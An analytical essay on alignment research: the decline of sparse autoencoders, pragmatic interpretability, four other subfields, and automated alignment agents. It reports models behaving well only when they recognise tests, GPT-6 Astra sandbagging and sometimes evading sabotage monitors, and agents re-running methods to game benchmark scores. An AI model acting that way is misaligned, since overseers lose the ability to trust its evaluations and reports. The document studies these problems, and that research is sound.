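The Google DeepMind team came to hold much the same view. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but recommends building a labelled dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. Among other discoveries, it credits SAEs with showing that models have internal signals for whether they know facts about a particular person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead without writing the plan down.

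SAEs also helped in an auditing game, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to work out what it was. But searching the training data for passages with a similar meaning was also effective, so the result is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed.

In an early version of the harmful-requests project's data, one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed the problem before the final comparison. The fix also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks, so the published comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

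Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature that responded mostly to punctuation separated the two with a score of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The researchers then found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation. They already knew about the flaw by then, which made it easier to find, so this does not prove that the probe would have exposed it first.

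The evidence for discovery is mostly a list of successes. It leaves out how many hours researchers spent on features that led nowhere, and what they would have found by other means in the same time. SAEs also can't reveal features they fail to learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three found only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. In 2022, Conjecture's first SAEs had recovered almost all the features in simpler artificial data. Language models may resemble either kind of data, or neither.

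### Judging research by its use

In the December 2025 post, the team extended its doubts from SAEs to the field's original aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks, which it had given up on, at least as its own main goal. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead".

Under the new approach, each project begins with a goal that would help advanced AI turn out well. Researchers usually can't study that goal directly because it concerns models that don't exist yet, so they choose a "proxy task" that can be measured on a current model and should track progress towards the goal. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and try more complicated ones only if those fail. The team still allows open exploration but aims to limit it to about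 two weeks, after which researchers should find a proxy task that tests their insight or move on.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for bad behaviour and found none. The model had become better at recognising tests, and this recognition was causing it to behave well. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to get a direction for "this is a test". When the researchers subtracted that direction during the tests, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple method. Researchers have to check that such behaviour reflects what the model would do outside a test, since changing the activations could itself cause errors.

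Google DeepMind's team also criticised its own earlier work. For much of 2024 it had judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. A better score on that measure did not show that a new design was more useful. The team felt that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper it had learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped. It learned much more from the harmful-requests task.

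The team gave other reasons for changing course in 2025. Models now showed behaviour worth explaining, including attempts to game their tests. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on models that use tools and reason over many pages of text. The team did not rule out fully understanding neural networks, and said others could reasonably keep trying. But it wanted ambitious research to show results on practical tasks as well.

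### Usefulness and understanding

Critics replied that a method can be useful without teaching anyone anything. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that understanding a model and changing what it does are separate measures of success. Looking inside a model takes extra work. If researchers who do this work are judged only by whether a metric improves, they compete with people who skipped it, and research that explains something without improving the metric gets dropped. According to the essay, the field would over time stop doing science and become a slower version of ordinary engineering.

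Other critics doubted more broadly that researchers can foresee which discoveries will matter. They asked how Newton or Darwin could have justified their work by its practical payoff within ten years. Supporters of the pragmatic approach answered that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that it may be possible to make AI much safer without a deep theory of intelligence.

The DeepMind team had partly anticipated the first objection. A proxy task can test understanding, for instance by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. Researchers who know why the model deceives should predict correctly. The team also warned against trusting the tasks too much. A lie detector could score perfectly by detecting when a model writes that it is about to lie, but miss every lie that the model does not announce.

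The two-week limit is harder to defend for basic research. OpenAI's study of curve detectors took months, and the toy models of superposition had no practical use of their own but led to the SAE. A team that followed the 2025 rules in 2020 might well have stopped before it found superposition or developed the SAE. But the field had far fewer methods in 2020, and models did much less that was worth explaining, so the rules could suit an established team in 2025 even if they would not have suited a team in 2020.

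### New methods in 2026

By 2026, some researchers were training language models to answer questions about activations. A researcher saves an activation from the model she is studying and feeds it to a second language model in place of a word. She then asks a question in plain English, such as whether the first model believes it is being tested. The second model has learned to answer from examples with known answers. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call the technique LatentQA and the second model an "activation verbaliser".

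The method is convenient because it needs neither a list of features nor a new probe for each question. But the explanation comes from a second model that nobody understands any better than the first. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* discusses a related method, NLA, whose developers admit they can't tell which part of an activation led to an explanation. In principle, the second model could also describe something the first model never represented. With an SAE, a researcher can at least see which features she is adding up, even if some of their labels are wrong.

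More ambitious research also continued. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper on a "global workspace" in language models, a term from a theory of consciousness in which many specialised processes share information through a central space. The paper's subject, how a whole model organises its information, is closer to the field's original aims than to DeepMind's new programme.

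Research on SAEs also continued, but they were now one method among many and no longer the field's best hope. Barez and colleagues devote much of their survey to SAEs and to successors such as transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. They separately discuss the known failures of SAEs, including features that never become active and features that change when training begins from different random numbers. The survey lists pragmatic and ambitious research as two of six approaches to the field. Others include studying how models learn and automating interpretability work.

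### Did the field shrink?

Mechanistic interpretability kept growing by nearly every available measure after Google DeepMind's 2025 post on sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's two largest funding rounds came after the post. Submissions to the interpretability workshop more than doubled between its late-2025 and July 2026 editions, though AI-written papers and looser rules account for some of that rise.

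The steep rise in conference papers in 2025 doesn't help here, although it seems to fit. Most of that year's submission deadlines passed while confidence in SAEs was still high, before the DeepMind team published its results.

The DeepMind team is the clearest case of researchers who changed methods but stayed in the field. Its salaries did not depend on SAEs, and it argued that interpretability researchers' skills, such as working with a model's activations and testing competing explanations of odd behaviour, carry over to new problems. *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, a list of the team's posts, shows that it was also advertising for applied interpretability researchers around the time of the negative results.

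However, whether the team stayed in the field depends on how the field is defined. The team said its new programme was no longer mechanistic interpretability because it had become something broader. The 2026 workshop counted linear probes as mechanistic work, so researchers who had dropped SAEs for probes could still submit papers, as could academics who had always used probes. Some of the field's apparent resilience may come from this broader definition.

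### Explaining growth after the setback

The growth counts strongly against the idea that SAEs alone kept the field going. It is weaker evidence that institutions did.

A slowdown could still come, because only 16 months passed between the DeepMind post and the 2026 workshop. A student who began a thesis on SAEs in 2024 would probably still have been working on it then, and many grants last two years. But if interest in the field had depended on faith in SAEs, workshop submissions should have been among the first things to fall, since workshop papers take only months and many come from newcomers who are free to choose another subject.

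A more serious problem is that the field always had other tools. Probes and steering were already available, and methods for answering questions about activations followed soon after. In the simple model where output depends on whichever is scarcer, tools or institutions, the episode would be a real test only if the tools had become worse overall, and they may even have improved. Researchers lost confidence in one tool that took a lot of compute, and learned that another that took little worked far better than they had thought. The episode shows only that the field could do without its favourite method while it had others.

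Momentum could also explain the growth. In Fujimura's account of cancer research, scientists eventually joined the field mainly because so many others had. Newcomers to interpretability in 2026 could likewise have joined because the field had mentors, jobs and a crowded workshop. Much of that momentum consists of institutions, so the two may not be separable. The models had also become more interesting. A chatbot that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested is a more attractive subject than a small network that predicts the next word, regardless of the tools and employers available.

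The institutional explanation is convincing for established researchers, because Google DeepMind kept paying its team while the team abandoned a year's work, which momentum could not have done. The evidence can't show whether newcomers came for jobs and mentors or because they were excited about better models. Sorting the workshop's papers by method would help. If the number of SAE papers fell while the total rose, newcomers were not coming for SAEs. If both rose, SAEs had lost standing with a few leading researchers but still appealed to everyone else.

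Two outside researchers used the SAEs that Google DeepMind had published in 2024 after the company's own team had moved on from the method. Jørgensen and Hansen, working at a Danish university with money from a Danish foundation, based their 2026 defence of SAEs on that collection. They first wrote their code on a machine with an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly to gamers.

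## Four other alignment subfields compared

Interpretability researchers were paid for years before sparse autoencoders were available to them, and the field kept growing after one of its leading teams gave them up. Funders of alignment research will want to know whether other subfields develop the same way. Agent foundations, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, debate, and the monitoring of models' written reasoning are useful comparisons because their tools and backing arrived in different orders.

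The figures come mainly from the September 2025 headcount of AI safety organisations, which has known faults, and from a review by Arb Research. The review counted papers and posts from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 under about 70 research agendas. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the same paper can appear under several agendas, and the review mostly captures work that is easy to write up. Its list of links grew from about 300 in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, partly because Arb searched harder, so comparing editions can't give a growth rate. The counts are too rough for a difference of a few papers between subfields to be meaningful, though a tenfold difference probably is.

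### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself. Its researchers want results that would hold for any sufficiently capable system, whatever its design.

One of their problems concerns an AI that builds its own successor. Suppose the AI acts only when it can prove, in some formal system of logic, that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor that follows the same rule, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove, in general, that its own proofs are reliable, so the AI can't approve a successor that uses the same system. It could approve one that uses a weaker system, but that successor could approve only a still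 weaker one, and so on.

This research needs little besides salaries. But a newcomer can't test an idea on a laptop, and solving one problem rarely produces software that helps with the next.

The main home of agent foundations was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit founded in 2000. MIRI made the subfield its focus in 2013, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. In 2017 it shifted towards more engineering-heavy research, but by the end of 2020 its leaders thought this programme had "largely failed". They kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, though it still planned to enlarge the research team.

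MIRI closed its agent foundations team within months. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet found funding. He had spent much of his research time that year on the decision that ended the team and on grant applications. MIRI (2024) explained in its end-of-year update that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that it would now concentrate on informing policymakers and the public.

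The headcount includes 18 full-time equivalents in agent foundations, but ten of those are at MIRI, which the list marks as closed in 2024. Of the other eight, five are at a group called Dovetail. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Dovetail's founder said the group averaged two full-time equivalents that year.

The work had 11 years of support and survived the loss of its main institution, but on a very small scale. Arb found ten outputs in the following year, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the website that holds Arb's data, lists Demski among the researchers. A neighbouring programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, received money from two British government bodies.

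A shortage of tools seems to me the more likely reason than a shortage of money, although ten people are too few to show much about what money can do. Olah's circuits team, which began in 2018, was no bigger, and within about five years outsiders had a method they could run on one graphics card.

Headcount may also be the wrong measure of a theoretical field, because a few people can change how a much larger group thinks without hiring any of them. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, hardly a neutral source, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency.

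### Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

To test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, an evaluator might give it a practice server to break into, a command line and a time limit. A program checks whether the model has retrieved a hidden file. The evaluator repeats the test many times because results vary between attempts, and may time a human expert on the same task for comparison. Other tests measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it could copy itself to a new computer.

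Three organisations account for most of the headcount: the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 full-time equivalents, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. All three were founded in 2023, according to the list. Arb Research counted 183 outputs on evaluations of every kind. The largest group was 57 attempts to make current models misbehave. The four categories closest to dangerous capabilities (general capabilities, autonomy, weapons of mass destruction and self-replication) together had 56. Sparse coding, Arb's heading for work on sparse autoencoders, had 44.

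Rough but usable tests existed before the British government created demand for them. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes how that team tested early versions of the model for the ability to gather resources and copy itself, before the release in March 2023. The British government announced its AI taskforce in April and turned it into an institute in November. Government money therefore can't explain how the subfield started, but it explains much of its later size, since the institute has half of the 100 staff.

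I doubt that tools or institutions were the main constraint on testing models for risks before 2023. A basic test needs a task, a way to mark it and permission to query the model, and a competent programmer can put one together in days. Funding was also available, but Open Philanthropy's 2021 call led to few grants for measuring risks. By 2023, such work was popular at MATS. The main change in between was that models had become more capable. GPT-2 was so far from being able to hack a server that testing it for that ability would have been pointless.

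Institutions could expand the work very quickly once there was something worth testing, because the tools were easy to make. Of the four subfields, this one best supports the view that organisations and customers drive growth, though its growth depended on a boom that no funder of alignment research had planned.

### Debate and weak-to-strong training

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. One copy of a model answers a question that a human judge can't check, a second copy argues against the answer, and training rewards whichever copy the judge finds more convincing.

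Suppose the answer depends on a 1,024-step calculation with one wrong step. The critic says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds the two copies disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by hand without having followed the rest. If this worked generally, honest debaters would tend to win and training would favour honesty.

But a dishonest debater may be able to build a false argument whose flaw nobody can find in a reasonable amount of time. The critic then can't say which half contains the mistake, and the procedure fails in the first round. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats this as one of the open problems researchers have to solve before a developer could use debate to argue that a model is safe. Another is that a model might avoid certain winning strategies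 during training, so that training never reinforces them.

Weak-to-strong training tackles the same problem with models in place of people. A weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, and researchers measure how far the stronger model outgrows its teacher:

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student scores 81% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 0.7 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Debate research seldom produces a numerical result with so little work.

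Laboratories have supported this research from the start. OpenAI had a dedicated team for it, called Superalignment, until 2024. A reader of Arb's 2024 review recalled press reports that OpenAI had dissolved the team, and that Jan Leike, one of its leaders, had complained that the company was not providing the computing power it had promised. The review's editors replied that work on the agenda continued elsewhere. That work was not large in scale. In the year to November 2025, seven years after the original idea, Arb found six outputs on debate and four on weak-to-strong training.

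For a long time outsiders could run few projects, because a serious debate experiment needs strong models and often paid human judges. This is no longer quite true. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists a study of how oversight scales, by Joshua Engels, Subhash Kantamneni and two colleagues, under *Weak-to-strong generalization*. Engels and Kantamneni also led the test of sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets, so some researchers do bring skills from interpretability into this area. Anthropic has since released a software environment for weak-to-strong research, with datasets and baseline results, so newcomers don't have to build experiments from scratch.

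As far as I can tell, debate has no comparably convenient tool, so comparing the two halves of the subfield may show whether a lack of tools was holding the work back. If it was, papers on weak-to-strong training should multiply over the next year or two while papers on debate do not. Arb's count ends too early to test this.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before producing the next word. On a long problem, it helps for the model to write down intermediate results and read them back. In 2022 researchers got models to do this by asking them to reason step by step, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to do it at length. The resulting text is called a chain of thought.

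This was an unexpected benefit for safety researchers. A second model can read the chain of thought and flag any passage in which the first plans to cheat, and the developer can then block the action or look more closely. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak says "we were lucky," because ten years earlier researchers expected AI agents to reason entirely in long lists of numbers that nobody could follow.

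Within ten months of o1's release, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had set out a research programme in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They warned that a model's chain of thought is an incomplete record of its reasoning and may drift from ordinary language. Arb counted 17 outputs on this kind of monitoring in the year to November 2025, compared with six for debate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all supported the work. New organisations played little part, and the headcount has only one entry for the field, with a staff of four. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum urged companies to fund research on the method in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), describing it as a fragile opportunity that technical and commercial pressures could end.

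That warning soon looked apt. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform without being caught, it succeeded. When asked to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and stressed that most of these results came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, Astra broke safety rules less often than the previous model.

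Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found similar reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the trouble isn't confined to one company. They describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions:

1. The model has to write out its reasoning, and need to do so for complex tasks.
2. People have to be able to read the text.
3. The text has to match what the model actually computed.
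4. The monitor has to catch harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor has to do better with the text than it would by watching the model's actions alone.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a monitor that checks only a model's actions catches 60 of 100 sabotage attempts, and one that also checks its written reasoning catches 90. If a new model's reasoning text omits its plans and the second monitor catches only 65, checking the reasoning adds little, even though the text is still legible.

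Astra also appears to meet the first condition less well, because it can do a much wider range of tasks without any written reasoning. Press reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, say it has a "looped" design that passes the same information through some of its layers several times before writing a word. This would let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

This subfield grew on a tool that arrived without an institution behind it and that safety researchers neither built nor control. Developers can gradually weaken it as a side effect of making models faster or more capable. Davies and Bearman think that most leading developers value monitoring, but that each may hesitate to make sacrifices to preserve it unless its competitors do the same. They want companies to publish one measurement for each of the five conditions. Each measurement has already come from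 at least one of the three companies they audited, but none of the three publishes all five. The tool will probably need an institution to last, because publicity alone may not be enough. OpenAI disclosed Astra's problem, drew a lot of criticism and released the model anyway.

It is too early to tell whether researchers will leave, but so far some have turned to explaining the decline. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026) examines how a training reward that measures the wrong thing makes a model harder to monitor. A private gift and a grant from Goodfire, the interpretability company, funded the work. OpenAI concluded that the field needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought, which is roughly what interpretability researchers have been offering since 2020.

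### Two rules for funders

Here are the four side by side. The dates for backing are approximate.

| Subfield | Main backing | What a newcomer could run | Full-time equivalents, September 2025 | Outputs in the year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Donations to MIRI, from 2013 | No shared software or tests | 18, or 8 without MIRI | 10 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Non-profits and the British government, from 2023 | Tests on any model they could query | 100 at three organisations | 56 |
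| Debate and weak-to-strong training | AI companies, from 2018 | Very little until recently | – | 10 |
| Reasoning monitoring | AI companies, from about 2025 | Monitors for open reasoning models | 4 at the only entry | 17 |

Tools don't reliably follow funding, though a funder might conclude from the circuits team that they do. The history of agent foundations suggests that they may not follow for 11 years. Debate had the backing of some of the world's richest companies and still has no standard experiment for outsiders. In evaluations, good tests did appear soon after people wanted them, but any competent team could make those to order. Funding first would not have helped with reasoning monitoring, because companies trained models to reason in text to make them better at mathematics and programming, and no alignment grant could have paid for that.

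The opposite rule is to wait for a tool and then fund the people who want to use it. Reasoning monitoring fits this rule best, because so much work followed so soon after o1. But waiting is risky when a tool can become less useful over time. Open Philanthropy took six months to make awards after its 2021 call, and the grants could last two years. A funder who moved at that speed after reading Korbak and Balesni's paper in July 2025 could have been paying for research until early 2028, more than a year after Astra came out in September 2026.

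Waiting also leaves the search for tools to others. Under this rule, nobody would have backed the circuits team. Agent foundations would have had no money, and whether that would have been a loss depends on how much one values the ideas MIRI's employee mentions.

Neither rule fits all four cases. The simple model in which the scarcer input limits output suggests that this is because each rule assumes the same input is always scarce. In agent foundations, the scarce input was probably tools. In evaluations, it was first capable models and then customers. In reasoning monitoring, it is now an agreement among companies to keep the reasoning readable, which a grant for researchers can't supply. A funder would have learned more from asking in each case what an extra researcher would do first than from following either rule.

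### What interpretability had and the others lacked

Interpretability's results were also easier for outsiders to understand, an advantage that money and tools don't fully explain. Someone who has never read a paper on alignment can make sense of a neuron that responds to curves, or a chatbot that calls itself the Golden Gate Bridge, more easily than a new theorem about self-trust.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers could also run cheap experiments on small models, and some of what they found, such as induction heads, appeared in much larger models too. Evaluation researchers can't rely on small models in this way, because they can't learn anything about a large model from a small one's failure on a hacking test. They can still do their work because anyone can pay to query a large model. The problem is worse for debate research, because its central question is what happens when the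 debaters are much cleverer than the judge.

People who work on evaluations and reasoning monitoring also gain the ordinary engineering skills that made interpretability a safe career choice, but those who work on agent foundations gain few of them. When MIRI closed its agent foundations team, the team's members were looking for grants.

The two subfields with the most output share at least some of these advantages, and agent foundations has almost none of them. That difference may matter as much as the order in which tools and institutions arrived. I don't see a way to separate the two explanations with only four cases, all from the same boom. Still, a funder who copies what worked for interpretability, with courses, mentors and start-up money, should expect less from it in a subfield where students can't get a result in their first month.

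### If the researchers are machines

All of this assumes that trained people are expensive. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported an experiment that calls this into question for part of alignment research. AI agents were set to fix ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics card, posted its result for the others and started again.

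A method's score on each benchmark was how far it moved the model from its untrained result towards a perfect one, as a fraction of the total distance. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which is lower for methods with uneven results. A method that scores 0.5 on each of two benchmarks gets 0.5 overall, whereas one that scores 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second gets only 0.3. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

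Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For the four faults where some human idea scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake it. At about $4 an hour for each agent, this cost roughly $170 plus the cost of the graphics cards, while a researcher who used the full eight hours earned $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

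The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The check for side effects would also miss most drops of less than about 11 points, and the models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases. But even if the agents' true performance is much lower than reported, proposing and trying out methods now takes very little human labour where a benchmark can measure the result.

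In a more striking test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early, mostly unaligned version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This helps the four subfields very unevenly. Weak-to-strong training has a score to maximise, and Anthropic had already put agents to work on it, as *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described in April. Anthropic concluded from that project that the bottleneck was moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If so, people who can design good evaluations will be in greater demand. Agent foundations has no score, so agents might produce a thousand plausible theorems and leave eight people to decide which of them matter.

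*Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that agents could first do the experimental work on oversight and on detecting scheming, and that people could then use the results to supervise harder research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is more pessimistic about tasks that people find hard to judge. Training pushes agents towards whatever satisfies a reviewer, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistake, in which case agreement among ten of them is little better evidence than one agent's answer.

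Reviewers are already struggling to check agents' work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, written up in dense jargon. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened. Even with cheap agents, trained people may therefore remain as scarce as ever, but spend their time checking experiments instead of running them.

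Some of that checking can be automated too. Chen and colleagues had another model look for cheating after each run, and it confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent had re-run the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its chain of thought, which the monitor could read and quote.
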